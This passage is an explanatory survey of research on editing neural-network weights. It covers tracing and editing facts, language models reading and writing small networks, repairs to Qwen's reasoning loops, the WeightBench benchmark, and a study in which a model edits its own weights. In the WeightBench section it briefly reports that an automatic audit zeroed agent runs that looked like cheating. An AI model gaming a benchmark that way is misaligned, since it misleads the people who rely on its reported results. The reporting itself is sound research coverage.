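ROME seemed to show that knowing where a model stores a fact helps in editing it. Tracing pointed to the middle layers, and edits there generalised best when Meng and colleagues averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this held for individual facts by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J and editing each one at several layers. If editing works best where a model stores a fact, a stronger tracing effect at a layer should mean a more successful edit there. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

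These percentages make the case look a little stronger than it is. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

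An edit may be able to override a fact from elsewhere in the network. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so if layer 15 contributes 3 points for "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 that contributes 8 points for "Paris" can outweigh it. The old fact would still be in the weights, which may explain why edited models return to their old answers under carefully designed prompts in work by Xie and colleagues, cited in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*

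Later results are mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in text in any order, tracing matched the best editing layers closely in one model (correlation 0.98) but poorly in another (0.33). *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with a default of the last three layers. Tracing raised the score on one test of generalisation from 70.9% to 75.0% but worsened the score on a matching test of side effects. Some current methods, including *Moir* (2026), still use tracing to choose which layers to edit.

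A successful edit also does not necessarily show where a behaviour normally comes from. Yavuz's groups of neurons are one example. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes another, in which editing a single attention head made a model as truthful as fine-tuning the whole model did, even though other evidence showed that truthfulness was not localised there.

This means that locating a cause, the second level of legibility, doesn't automatically lead to the third, changing it cleanly. Tracing shows where information passes, but not how later layers will respond to a change. Hase and colleagues still think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point, and ROME did benefit from the correct insight that MLPs recall facts at the last token of a subject's name.

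But ROME has to use gradient descent to find the activations that mean "in Paris", because no one understands them well enough to write them down. Facts are also an easy case, because each has a subject that can serve as a key. Meng and colleagues say that their methods don't cover mathematical or procedural knowledge, which a system trying to improve its own reasoning would most need to edit.

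## Can language models read and write small networks without training them?

ROME and its successors calculate new weights with formulas that people worked out in advance. A more flexible editor would read the weights and choose the new values itself. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post reporting that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, can read and write the weights of small networks. They gave Astra a network's weights as rows of numbers and asked in plain English what the network did. In other experiments, they described a task and asked for weights that would perform it.

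They called this weight-space programming. *Physics2Weight* (2026), which applies the idea to equations from physics, puts it in symbols. If S describes the task, A is the network's architecture and θ stands for all its weights, writing a network in a single attempt means

θ₀ = LLM(S, A)

If the language model can also test the network, it uses the results Eₖ of each test to revise the weights:

θₖ₊₁ = LLM(S, A, θₖ, Eₖ)

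Here the language model has to work out each change by reasoning about the task and the network, whereas gradient descent would calculate it from the slope of the error.

### The MIT experiments

Four of the networks played miniature versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10×10 grid. Astra received about 17,000 weights for each, with no tools and no list of possible answers, and named all four games. Kundu (2026) summarises the other results in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, which repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Astra correctly identified whether each of three image generators drew circles, squares or triangles, but described the filled-in shapes as outlines. From the middle layers of three small language models, it worked out whether the training text was Python code, Japanese in Roman letters or English. It also identified exactly which attention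 heads copy earlier text.

But Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two versions of a larger language model, Gemma 3 270M, was sycophantic (tended to agree with users whatever they said). When it could also look at the models' attention patterns on prompts that Astra had written, it picked the right version in all three pairs.

For the writing experiments, Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the rules and source code of a game and a network whose weights were all zero. The network had 600 inputs, two layers of 32 neurons and 6 outputs, one for each action. Every neuron and output also has a bias, a constant that it adds to its total, so the number of values to set is

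(600 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 6 + 6) = 20,486

Astra set them in one reply, without running any code, and the Breakout network scored 517. For comparison, Takehi and colleagues trained a network of the same design with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning. In PPO, the network plays repeatedly, and gradient descent makes the moves that led to higher scores more likely. After 500 million steps of play, the trained network scored 25.

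Astra also wrote a network of about 1.5 million weights that plays Go on a small board. Without running the network, Astra produced a version that beat two much smaller networks trained with PPO. With up to 50 batches of practice games, it produced a version that beat a network of the same size trained on 20 million games. In the remaining experiments, Astra edited a failing car controller and a small Qwen language model.

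### The Turing Institute's replication

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in London began a three-day check of these claims the next day. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they had Astra write three new Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. The table compares the networks' average scores with the MIT results.

| | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
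|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's network, MIT | 517 | 53 | 53 |
| Astra's networks, Turing Institute | 457 | 26 | 66 |
| PPO, 100 million steps | 16 | 6 | 26 |
| PPO, 500 million steps | 25 | 89 | 55 |

Astra might have memorized a Breakout network from its training data. To test this, Goworek and colleagues invented a mirror-image version of the game and an upside-down version. Astra's network for ordinary Breakout scored 0.5 on the mirror-image version and 0 on the upside-down one. When the researchers described the new versions to Astra, it wrote networks that averaged 515 on both. Astra could not have memorized the right weights for these games, because they did not exist until it wrote them.

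The comparison with PPO is much less impressive than it looks. Goworek and colleagues think the MIT group probably tuned PPO badly, and they point to a fine-tuned version that scored about 679 on Breakout, though that score may have been computed differently. Even the MIT group's PPO network beat Astra's on Seaquest. Astra did better when Goworek and colleagues asked it for a Python program instead of weights, and its Breakout program scored 696. Earlier models could also write good programs for these games before they could write good networks. These findings suggest that Astra first works out a program and then translates it into weights.

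### How a rule becomes weights

A good Breakout player moves the paddle to where the ball will land. The network has one input for each kind of object in each cell of the board, set to 1 if the object is there and 0 if it isn't. A simplified neuron with made-up numbers shows how to turn this strategy into weights. The neuron should become active when a falling ball will land to the right of the paddle.

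The columns are numbered 0 to 9 from the left and the rows 0 to 9 from the top, with the paddle in row 9. The ball moves diagonally, one column and one row at a time. If it is moving right from column x and row y, it reaches the paddle's row in column x + (9 − y), unless it hits a wall first. The inputs don't include x or y, but exactly one ball input is 1 at any time, so the writer can work out the landing column for each cell beforehand and use it as the weight from that cell's ball input. For a ball in column 3 and row 5, the weight is 3 + 4 = 7. The weight from the paddle input in column p is −p, so a paddle in column 4 contributes −4. The neuron's total is 7 − 4 = 3, which means the ball will land three columns to the right of the paddle.

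The neuron should stay silent if the ball is moving left. The network also has inputs for the ball's trail, which marks its previous cell, and the writer can use them like this:

- Add 100 times the column number to each ball weight.
- Give the trail input in column t the weight −100t.
- Set the bias to −100.

If the ball came from column 2, these changes contribute 300 − 200 − 100 = 0, and the total is still 3. If it came from column 4, they contribute 300 − 400 − 100 = −200, so the total is −197, and a neuron that passes on only positive totals outputs 0. A neuron in the next layer can multiply the result by 500 and cap it at 1, so that any positive distance switches that neuron fully on and makes the network choose "right".

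Astra's actual network works in a similar way. Only 6 of the 32 neurons in its first layer do anything. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after any bounces off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The weights into this layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so its neurons act as switches. The network ignores the bricks. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero, whereas a network trained with PPO uses nearly all of its weights, and half of them are smaller than about 0.08.

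### Turning the weights back into code

A reader can recover the rule in the simplified example by noticing that the weights rise steadily from column to column. Goworek and colleagues tested whether this works on Astra's real network. They gave the weights, the rules of the game and its source code to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra, and asked for a Python program that plays the same way. Both could use Python to analyse the weights but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Claude took about six minutes and Astra about four.

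Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tested. Their average score over 1,000 games was 502.9, the same as the network's. Claude and Astra described the neurons in the same way, and their description matched the design notes Astra had written with the weights. They could reproduce the network's outputs even when the team told them nothing about the game. They inferred that the inputs formed a 10×10 grid, and Claude named the ball, its trail and the paddle.

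Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, wrote a Breakout network that scored only 1. The programs that language models decompiled from this network matched its moves in every state tested, including its mistakes, so the models are unlikely to have just written a sensible Breakout program from their knowledge of the game.

People have compiled programs into weights before. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which translates programs written in RASP, a language designed to describe what transformers compute. An instruction that gathers information from other tokens becomes an attention head, and one that transforms each token's own values becomes an MLP. The translation is mechanical, so a person has to supply the exact program. Astra starts from a description of the game, so it has to invent the strategy as well as encode it. It is also less reliable than a compiler, and one of its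 three Breakout networks scored only 307.

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to give interpretability researchers networks whose mechanisms they already know, and Khan and colleagues tested their agents on compiled networks for the same reason. Language models could supply more varied networks of this kind. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, describes an extreme example in which Drew Breunig used Claude Opus 5.5 to build an emulator of the Nintendo Entertainment System's processor into the weights of Qwen3.5-4B. The emulator can run *Super Mario Bros*, although very slowly.

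### Tasks without a program

A processor has an exact specification, and a few rules are enough to play Breakout well, but people usually train networks for tasks that nobody can reduce to rules, such as recognising handwriting. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that classifies images of handwritten digits, again in one reply and without tools. Astra designed a first layer that detects strokes, the insides of loops and ink in certain regions, and a second layer that compares the results with several hand-drawn versions of each digit.

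| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Astra's networks, average of three | 50% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82% |
| Training on 60,000 images | 97% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so Astra turned general knowledge of digits into working weights. Its network recognised 0s and 1s fairly well but got most 9s wrong. When Goworek and colleagues asked for a network that reads digits turned on their side, the one Astra wrote was right 49% of the time, so Astra wasn't recalling a known network here either.

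The middle row of the table helps to explain the failure. Comparing an image x with each digit's average image m means calculating m·x − ‖m‖²/2 for each digit and choosing the largest result. Astra could easily have written this single-layer network if it had been given the average images. Skill at setting weights couldn't replace that missing data. A training method extracts such details from examples automatically.

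Other networks written by language models also depend on known designs. Kundu had Claude write networks for simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and each one used a textbook controller. In four of five environments, they beat PPO networks trained for 100,000 steps. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) cites a study by Sato and colleagues in which Claude wrote small networks to solve equations from physics. Those networks were exact only when Claude built a known solution into them.

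Known designs can still be useful. Oksanen asked Astra and a version of Claude Fable to write a 253-weight network that steers a tractor, with every weight starting at zero. Each model could test its network 25 times in simulation, and both produced working controllers. From the same start, a search method that tries random variations and keeps the best ones did not find a working controller. The models' controllers later steered a real tractor without human intervention. Gradient descent produced more accurate steering but needed far more simulation.

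Go is harder to fit into this pattern because a few rules are not enough to play it well. Kundu repeated the experiment, and Claude wrote a network that won between 85% and 94% of its games against each of three opponents trained with PPO. But these opponents were much weaker than those in the MIT experiment. Beating them shows that Claude encoded some useful principles of play, but playing Go well requires much more.

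### If nobody trains the network, does it need to be a transformer?

Transformers became popular partly because gradient descent trains them efficiently. A different architecture may suit a language model that writes weights directly. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, asked three language models to write systems that answer multiple-choice science questions. Each model got only ten example questions, but it could write its own practice questions and test its system on them.

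When the language models could choose the structure, all three built a table of facts. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4,288 short statements and converted each into a list of the concepts it mentions. To answer a question, the system checks how well each fact matches both the question and a possible answer. If k lists the concepts in a fact, q those in the question and o those in the answer but not in the question, the answer's basic score is the largest value of

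(k·q) × (k·o)

over all facts. One test question was "Which adaptation helps a bird fly?" The fact "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly" shares concepts with the question and with the answer "hollow bones", which therefore won easily. A fact that matches only one of the two scores zero.

Claude's first table answered 50.8% of the questions correctly, and revisions raised this to 54.4%. When Claude instead wrote the weights of a two-layer transformer, the transformer answered 36.1% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Ok and Lee attribute the difference to interference. A transformer stores facts under keys that overlap, as in the two-neuron network, while the table's rows rarely overlap because each has only about seven of the 3,368 concepts. Deleting one row changed about one of the 3,530 test answers.

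The table also beat networks that Ok and Lee trained from scratch on 3,358 questions, but this isn't a fair comparison of writing and training, because Claude had already learned science from an enormous amount of text. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which had also been trained on a great deal of text, scored 82.1% after fine-tuning on the questions. Claude could explain every row of its table because the table is closer to a database than to an ordinary neural network. Such a table is easy to edit, but we can learn little from it about whether Claude can understand the dense weights that training produces.

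### Reading trained networks from their first layer

The game-playing networks in the reading experiments were trained. Goworek and colleagues repeated those experiments, and both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the game in all 12 attempts. When the team shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so their answers depended on the weights.

Much of the answer is visible in the first layer, however. Each input represents one kind of object in one cell, and 32 weights lead from it to the first layer. The combined size of those weights is

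√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

The blogger Sean Goedecke calculated this for every input and plotted the results on the grid. Breakout's paddle appeared as a row along the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze was easy to see. Training produces these pictures because gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the value of its input. If an object never appears in a cell, that input is always zero, so its weights keep their small starting values. The first layer is therefore a rough map of where each object appeared during training.

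To test whether Astra can identify more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. In Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and chooses "do nothing" to hit it. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but wrongly described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. In the second game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the asteroid's route well but missed that the ship fired the shots, and it called the game Frogger each time.

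Astra did better in one of its three attempts at the third game, in which the player stays on the middle row and the actions "up" and "down" fire shots. It noticed that these actions had strong weights even though the player never moved up or down, concluded that they must do something else, and guessed with 64% confidence that they fired at targets. This is reasoning about how the network works, but Astra did it in only one of nine attempts across the three games.

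Weaker models can also get some information from the map. Willison reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, running on his laptop, could interpret weights. Goworek and colleagues found that the model named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 when the weights were shuffled.

To remove the map, Kundu trained networks on the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory, which have no spatial layout. Claude still named three of the four games, in 14 of 20 attempts. But researchers have published lists of which bytes store each object's position, so Claude may have recognised the bytes that mattered for a familiar game.

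### Reading or remembering?

If Claude can use remembered facts about Atari, it may do the same for other common training tasks. Ahmed tested this in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight as text, with no tools and no class names. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs in ten classes. The dataset's standard order puts vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six. Claude named CIFAR-10 with 90% confidence and correctly noticed that the output weights separated these two groups.

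Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the classifier's accuracy unchanged. Claude found the new groups from the weights, but it named the outputs from its memory of CIFAR-10's standard order. For example, it called output 2 "bird", although that output now recognised aeroplanes. Every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong.

Claude also named CIFAR-10 for all three classifiers trained on photographs of fast food, and it mistook a very accurate classifier of satellite images for one that recognises animals. When the weights were scrambled, its best guess was still CIFAR-10, although its confidence dropped to 45%. But it correctly worked out from the numbers that one classifier had stopped after about three training steps. Ahmed ran most of these tests once and did not test Astra.

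Kundu found a similar split between structure and meaning. In his version of the language-model experiment, Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, although two of the three models had learned Python code and Japanese. The heads it identified in those attempts always included the correct copying head. It also recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, and it picked out the sycophantic version of Gemma from weights alone in all six attempts. Astra had failed at this last task, but Kundu gave Claude the vocabulary and the weights that connect words to activations.

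### What does it mean to understand weights here?

The copying heads are the best evidence of understanding in a trained network. Astra found them by multiplying weight matrices, a technique that interpretability researchers developed and that Takehi and colleagues had not mentioned to it. Goworek and colleagues quote Neel Nanda as saying that Astra is surprisingly good at "old school mechanistic interpretability research" and isn't doing anything spooky. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the ability probably emerged only because Astra had learned from people's earlier experiments. On either account, language models apply methods that human researchers could also use, rather than a special sense for numbers.

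These methods get harder to apply as networks grow. Oksanen cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. Naming a game from 17,000 weights is possible because the map in the first layer is enough, but tracing a computation requires following the numbers through every layer. Writing weights as text also makes a large model harder to fit into a prompt, because each weight takes several tokens. Kundu measured 4.63 tokens per weight at three decimal places.

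Networks written by a language model do very well on the five levels of legibility. Astra and Claude could predict their moves and say which neuron was responsible for what. For trained networks, they usually knew which inputs mattered and sometimes recognised a familiar mechanism, but they often couldn't say what an action did. Goworek and colleagues decompiled only networks that language models had written. Writing a short program that makes the same moves as a PPO-trained Breakout network with nearly all of its weights in use would be much stronger evidence that a language model can read networks.

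## Can language models repair trained language models by editing their weights?

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, has over 800 million weights, far too many to put in a prompt. So when Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen better at mathematics, they gave Astra a Python session in which it could load, analyse and overwrite the weights. Astra could also run Qwen, but it couldn't use gradient descent. Goworek and colleagues report the objection that this setup is very different from reading weights "natively", the word used in the MIT post's title.

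### The edit to Qwen

Qwen can reason in writing before it answers, but it tends to repeat itself until it runs out of space. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra's repair had four parts:

1. Run Qwen on practice problems. Astra could do this up to 50 times, with a batch of problems each time. According to *Self-WSP* (2026), it never saw the test questions.
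2. Find what drives the repetition. Astra traced it to one direction in the activations, u, which the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write to.
3. Change the weights responsible. Astra chose 64 neurons in each of the two layers. Each neuron writes to 1,024 activations, so the edit covered 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.
4. Check the edited model on practice problems.

The successful session took about 20 hours, according to Инк, a Russian business magazine.

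Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, examined the released weights and found that the edit has a simple form. Let the columns of W be the weights through which the 64 neurons write, and let u have length 1. Then

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

Suppose u is (1, 0) and a neuron writes (0.5, 1). The part along u is (0.5, 0), and subtracting it six times leaves (−2.5, 1). The neuron now writes five times as much along u, in the opposite direction, and the rest of its output stays the same. Subtracting the part once would remove it from these neurons, but reversing it also helps cancel what other parts of the network write along u. When Qwen was looping, the cosine between its activations and u fell from 0.21 to 0.07 at layer 15.

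Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor. The table gives percentage scores before and after each edit. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K consists of school-level word problems.

| Test | Astra's edit | Claude's edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 → 48.1 | 6.7 → 58.1 |
| GSM8K | 13.8 → 67.1 | 11.6 → 68.2 |
| IFEval | 21.0 → 62.3 | 22.2 → 54.2 |

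With Astra's edit, the share of MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit fell from 93% to 33%.

Claude found a different repair. It edited the last step of the network, which turns activations into a score for each possible token. It changed the scores of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning, and it shrank all the scores, which makes the model's choices more random. If the token that continues a loop scores 4 and the only alternative scores 2, the model continues the loop 88% of the time. Halving both scores lowers this to 73%, and the chance of continuing ten times in a row drops from 28% to 4%. Shrinking the scores alone raised Qwen to about 21% on MATH-500 and produced nearly all of the gain on IFEval.

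### Did Qwen get better at mathematics?

Qwen could already solve many of these problems. When Syed turned off its written reasoning, the unedited model scored 41.0% on MATH-500. With Astra's edit, it scored 37.2%, a drop small enough to be chance. With reasoning on and the MIT settings, Syed measured 52.1% for the edited model, so Qwen benefits from long reasoning if it can finish. The edit made that reasoning usable, but there is no sign that it taught Qwen any mathematics.

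Sato (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology*, found something similar when Claude edited Qwen for problems in biology. Across 600 comparisons, the number of correct answers rose from 64 to 100. In 64 comparisons, only the edited model was right. In 36 of these, the original had computed the correct value but failed to submit it properly, and in 13 others the edit corrected the calculation. These totals imply that 28 answers went from right to wrong.

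Gemma 3 270M rarely loops, so it had no such obstacle to remove, and it gained almost nothing. Astra raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report. Claude did no better with Gemma in Kundu's version. Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra presumably have too many causes to fix by removing a single direction.

### Sampling settings and ordinary training

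Goworek and colleagues also report the criticism that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, and Syed's measurements support it. The MIT settings allowed 32,768 tokens and penalised any token that had already appeared. Without the penalty, Astra's edit raised the MATH-500 score only from about 15% to 19% with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and from about 16% to 24% with a limit of 8,192. The edited model still averages about 22,000 tokens per answer under the MIT settings, so a short limit cuts off most of its reasoning.

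Gradient descent can stop the loops with far fewer resources. Syed trained Qwen on solutions it had written with reasoning turned off, changing only 140 of its weights. This raised its score at 4,096 tokens to 39.0%. With 1,398 weights, 50 examples were enough, and training took about two minutes on one GPU. Much of this edit works like a bias. Qwen's layers have no biases, but some of their internal values hardly vary. If one of these values is always close to 2.2, adding 0.1 to an outgoing weight adds about 0.22 to the output, whatever the input.

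Under the MIT settings, Astra's edit scored 52.1%, compared with 46.7% for the best of Syed's. Combining Astra's edit with one of the trained edits at half strength scored 62.2% and halved the length of the answers. That score is slightly inflated because Syed chose the strength by comparing three values on the test questions. Still, the two methods evidently changed different things.

### Repairing a controller in one reply

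Astra could not run any tests while repairing the car controller, a network of 171,664 weights that drove a simulated car into a ramp, where the car stalled. In a single reply, Astra changed about 6,000 of the weights (3.5%), and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

Kundu had Claude repair two other controllers in the same way. One failed to drive a car out of a valley, and its success rate rose from 0% to 100%. The other made a lunar lander hover instead of landing, and its success rate rose from 0% to 85.6%. But both repaired networks follow textbook control rules. For the car, the rule is to push in whichever direction it is already moving. Claude seems to have replaced each bad rule with a textbook one, which doesn't require finding out why the old weights failed.

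### WeightBench

These demonstrations leave open how often such edits succeed. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set language models 42 tasks on networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion weights. They limited how often an agent could run each network, and allowed no runs at all on some tasks, because an agent with unlimited runs could find an edit by trial and error. An edit's score is

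S = G × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

where G is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, D is the loss on other tests, and u and c are the shares it used of its budgets for changing weights and for computation. An agent that achieves half the possible improvement, lowers other scores by 10% and uses half of each budget gets 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.36.

| Track | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
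|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a network | 10 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Fix a fault | 13 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Recognise impossible edits | 5 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Write a network from scratch | 6 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Compress without data | 8 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The agents were good at reading small networks, and the best ones could write working controllers, but none repaired a language model nearly as well as gradient descent did. Four of the repair tasks involved reasoning loops like Qwen's. Opus scored above zero on three of them, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one. GPT-6.1-sol did not attempt these four, so its repair score covers only nine tasks. All the agents did badly at compression, which required them to remove or simplify weights without any data to test the result on.

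Marasini and colleagues mixed difficult but possible edits with impossible ones, which required knowledge the target had never learned. The agent had to decide which edits were worth attempting. No agent scored better than about 0.5, the score expected from guessing. This is a serious weakness, because an agent that can't distinguish a blocked ability from a missing one can't determine whether there is anything to repair.

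All these scores may be too low. An automatic audit gave zero to any run that looked like cheating, including 11 of Opus's 77, and nobody had yet reviewed those runs. Also, about half of the reference solutions used information the agents didn't have, such as practice data. Marasini and colleagues did not test Astra.

### Writing prompt examples into the weights

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, got much better results on a narrower problem. Their target, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, could give antonyms, name capitals, form past tenses, translate words into French, double numbers and add 7 to them, but only if its prompt contained examples of the task. Without examples, it was right 0.3% of the time and usually just copied the input. Skianis and Likas gave four editors 16 examples of each task and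 up to 50 runs of the model, and asked them to change its weights so that it could do the tasks without examples in the prompt.

Most of the editors' solutions used the same idea. Examples in a prompt shift the model's activations at the last token in nearly the same direction, whatever the question. The editor measured this shift and stored it in a few neurons that had been almost inactive. Each neuron's incoming weights made it respond to the layout of the prompt, and its outgoing weights added the shift.

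With 16 examples in the prompt, the unedited model averaged 89.3%. Four kinds of fine-tuning on the same examples averaged between 86.5% and 88.2%.

| Editor | Finished runs | All runs | Allowed only the 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.5% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 92.6% | 81.0% |

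The last column is lower because the editors already knew the tasks. In the standard runs they added word pairs of their own, which sometimes covered most of the hidden test inputs. When they could use only the 16 examples, Argon was the only one that stayed level with fine-tuning. (The figure for Fable comes from one set of examples instead of three.)

How well the edits worked also depended on the exact layout of the prompt. When Skianis and Likas rephrased the prompt as a question and answer, the score for Fable's edits dropped to 13%, while putting examples in the prompt scored 89% and one kind of fine-tuning scored 48%. When editors saw four layouts in advance, their edits averaged 78% across them. Argon's edits also lowered the model's ability to learn other tasks from examples by 13 percentage points on average.

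### What kinds of fault can an editor repair?

The edits to Qwen's loops and the edits that replaced prompt examples both made an existing ability easier to use. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, proves a limit that helps explain why adding an ability is harder. Editing a single linear layer can only change how it combines the features it receives from earlier layers. Suppose the layer receives two features, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is active. The best linear formula gives 0.5 in all four cases, so no weights for this layer will work. The editor has to make an earlier part of the network compute a new feature.

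An editor can sometimes avoid this problem by reusing what the network already computes. In *WeightCode* (Li, Cui et al., 2026), Claude wrote programs that edit trained networks. One of these networks was a small transformer that could follow combined commands for walking, looking and running. It had been trained on "jump" only by itself, and it failed every command that combined "jump" with other words. Claude's program gave "jump" the average of the internal representations of "walk", "look" and "run", and added an output for jumping. Changing 257 weights raised accuracy on the failed commands from 0% to 99.8%, and the old commands still worked.

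Argon built new computations in one of Skianis and Likas's tests. It received a one-sentence description of each arithmetic task and some inputs without answers, and wrote circuits that gave the right answer for every number the researchers tried. Each circuit used about ten million weights, and one left the model unable to predict ordinary text. Claude had the grammar of the commands and Argon could add and double, so both could work from an exact rule, but nobody has such a rule for solving competition problems.

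### How much was search?

A good score after an edit doesn't show that the editor understood the network, because it may have found the edit by searching, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra look for a repair to Qwen's mathematics three separate times, with 50 runs of the model each time. The gains on MATH-500 were 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 percentage points. The best edit changed 1,023 weights and the worst about a million. An editor that understood the fault should get more consistent results.

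Choosing the best of many edits also inflates the practice score. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 64 questions correctly. If an editor tries 20 useless edits, the best will on average appear to improve the score by about 12 points. Hu and colleagues found a much larger gap with Qwen3.5-9B. Astra's best mathematics edit gained 29.7 points on the practice questions but lost 0.4 on the test. Astra did not keep this edit. In 6 of 16 searches across several subjects, it returned the original weights because further checks didn't confirm the improvement. These checks are a sensible way to avoid useless edits, but they rely on testing the model rather than reading its weights.

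The successful repairs were also in different places. Astra stopped the loops by editing layers 15 and 19 in the MIT experiment, but all three of its edits for Hu and colleagues were in layer 23. Claude's repair was at the output, and Syed's trained edits were concentrated in the first three layers. Syed also got 43.4% by training 139,750 weights at random positions, which is slightly more weights than Astra changed. The choice of weights may therefore matter little when an editor changes that many, and a successful repair doesn't identify the source of the loops.

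But Astra can't have been searching blindly, since 50 blind trials among 800 million weights would find nothing useful. Syed found that the neurons Astra edited write 40% to 56% more strongly along u in looping answers than in finished ones, so Astra had found a signal that accompanies the fault. Kundu's results also suggest that much of the improvement came from diagnosis, because Claude reached 51.4% with only 10 batches of practice problems and 58.1% with 50. In Skianis and Likas's experiments, a fixed script that copied the editors' usual method did well on antonyms and capitals but scored about 38% on French and close to zero on arithmetic. The editors succeeded on French and arithmetic by adapting the method.

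Some faults can be repaired without search or a language model. Yao wrote a fixed procedure that measures a network, chooses among several standard repairs, and undoes any that fail a test. It chose correctly 83% of the time, compared with 33% for a language model with 27 billion weights and the same tools. That model is much weaker than Astra, so the comparison provides little evidence about the best editors.

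The best evidence of understanding is that the repairs work on other networks. Li, Cui and colleagues took ten programs that Claude had written to make image classifiers cope with degraded pictures and ran them, without further help from Claude, on five separately trained networks of the same design. On average, each program kept between 83% and 110% of its original gain, while copying the original weight changes to the new networks achieved almost nothing. Search helped, since Claude had tested up to eight candidates while writing each program, but the programs could find the right weights in networks Claude had never seen.

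## Has any model improved itself by editing its own weights?

Astra edited a much smaller model when it repaired Qwen. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint of 16 November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues instead had a model edit itself. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights, and its best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

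*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model on data it generated itself, but gradient descent still set the new weights. Fan and colleagues, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other American universities, blocked gradient descent, so every new value came from code the model wrote. They believe they are the first to show this. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that nobody seemed to have independently replicated the result by 26 November.

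### A session

Each session starts with a diagnosis. The model answers 256 practice problems and learns how many answers were right, how many ran out of tokens and how many of those ended in repetition. It then takes one action at a time:

- It can run Python code that reads or replaces its weights, up to 200 times.
- It can answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both.
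- It can record its activations on texts of its choice.

The last two actions share a budget of 20 runs. The copy that does the reasoning keeps its original weights throughout, so a bad edit can't damage it.

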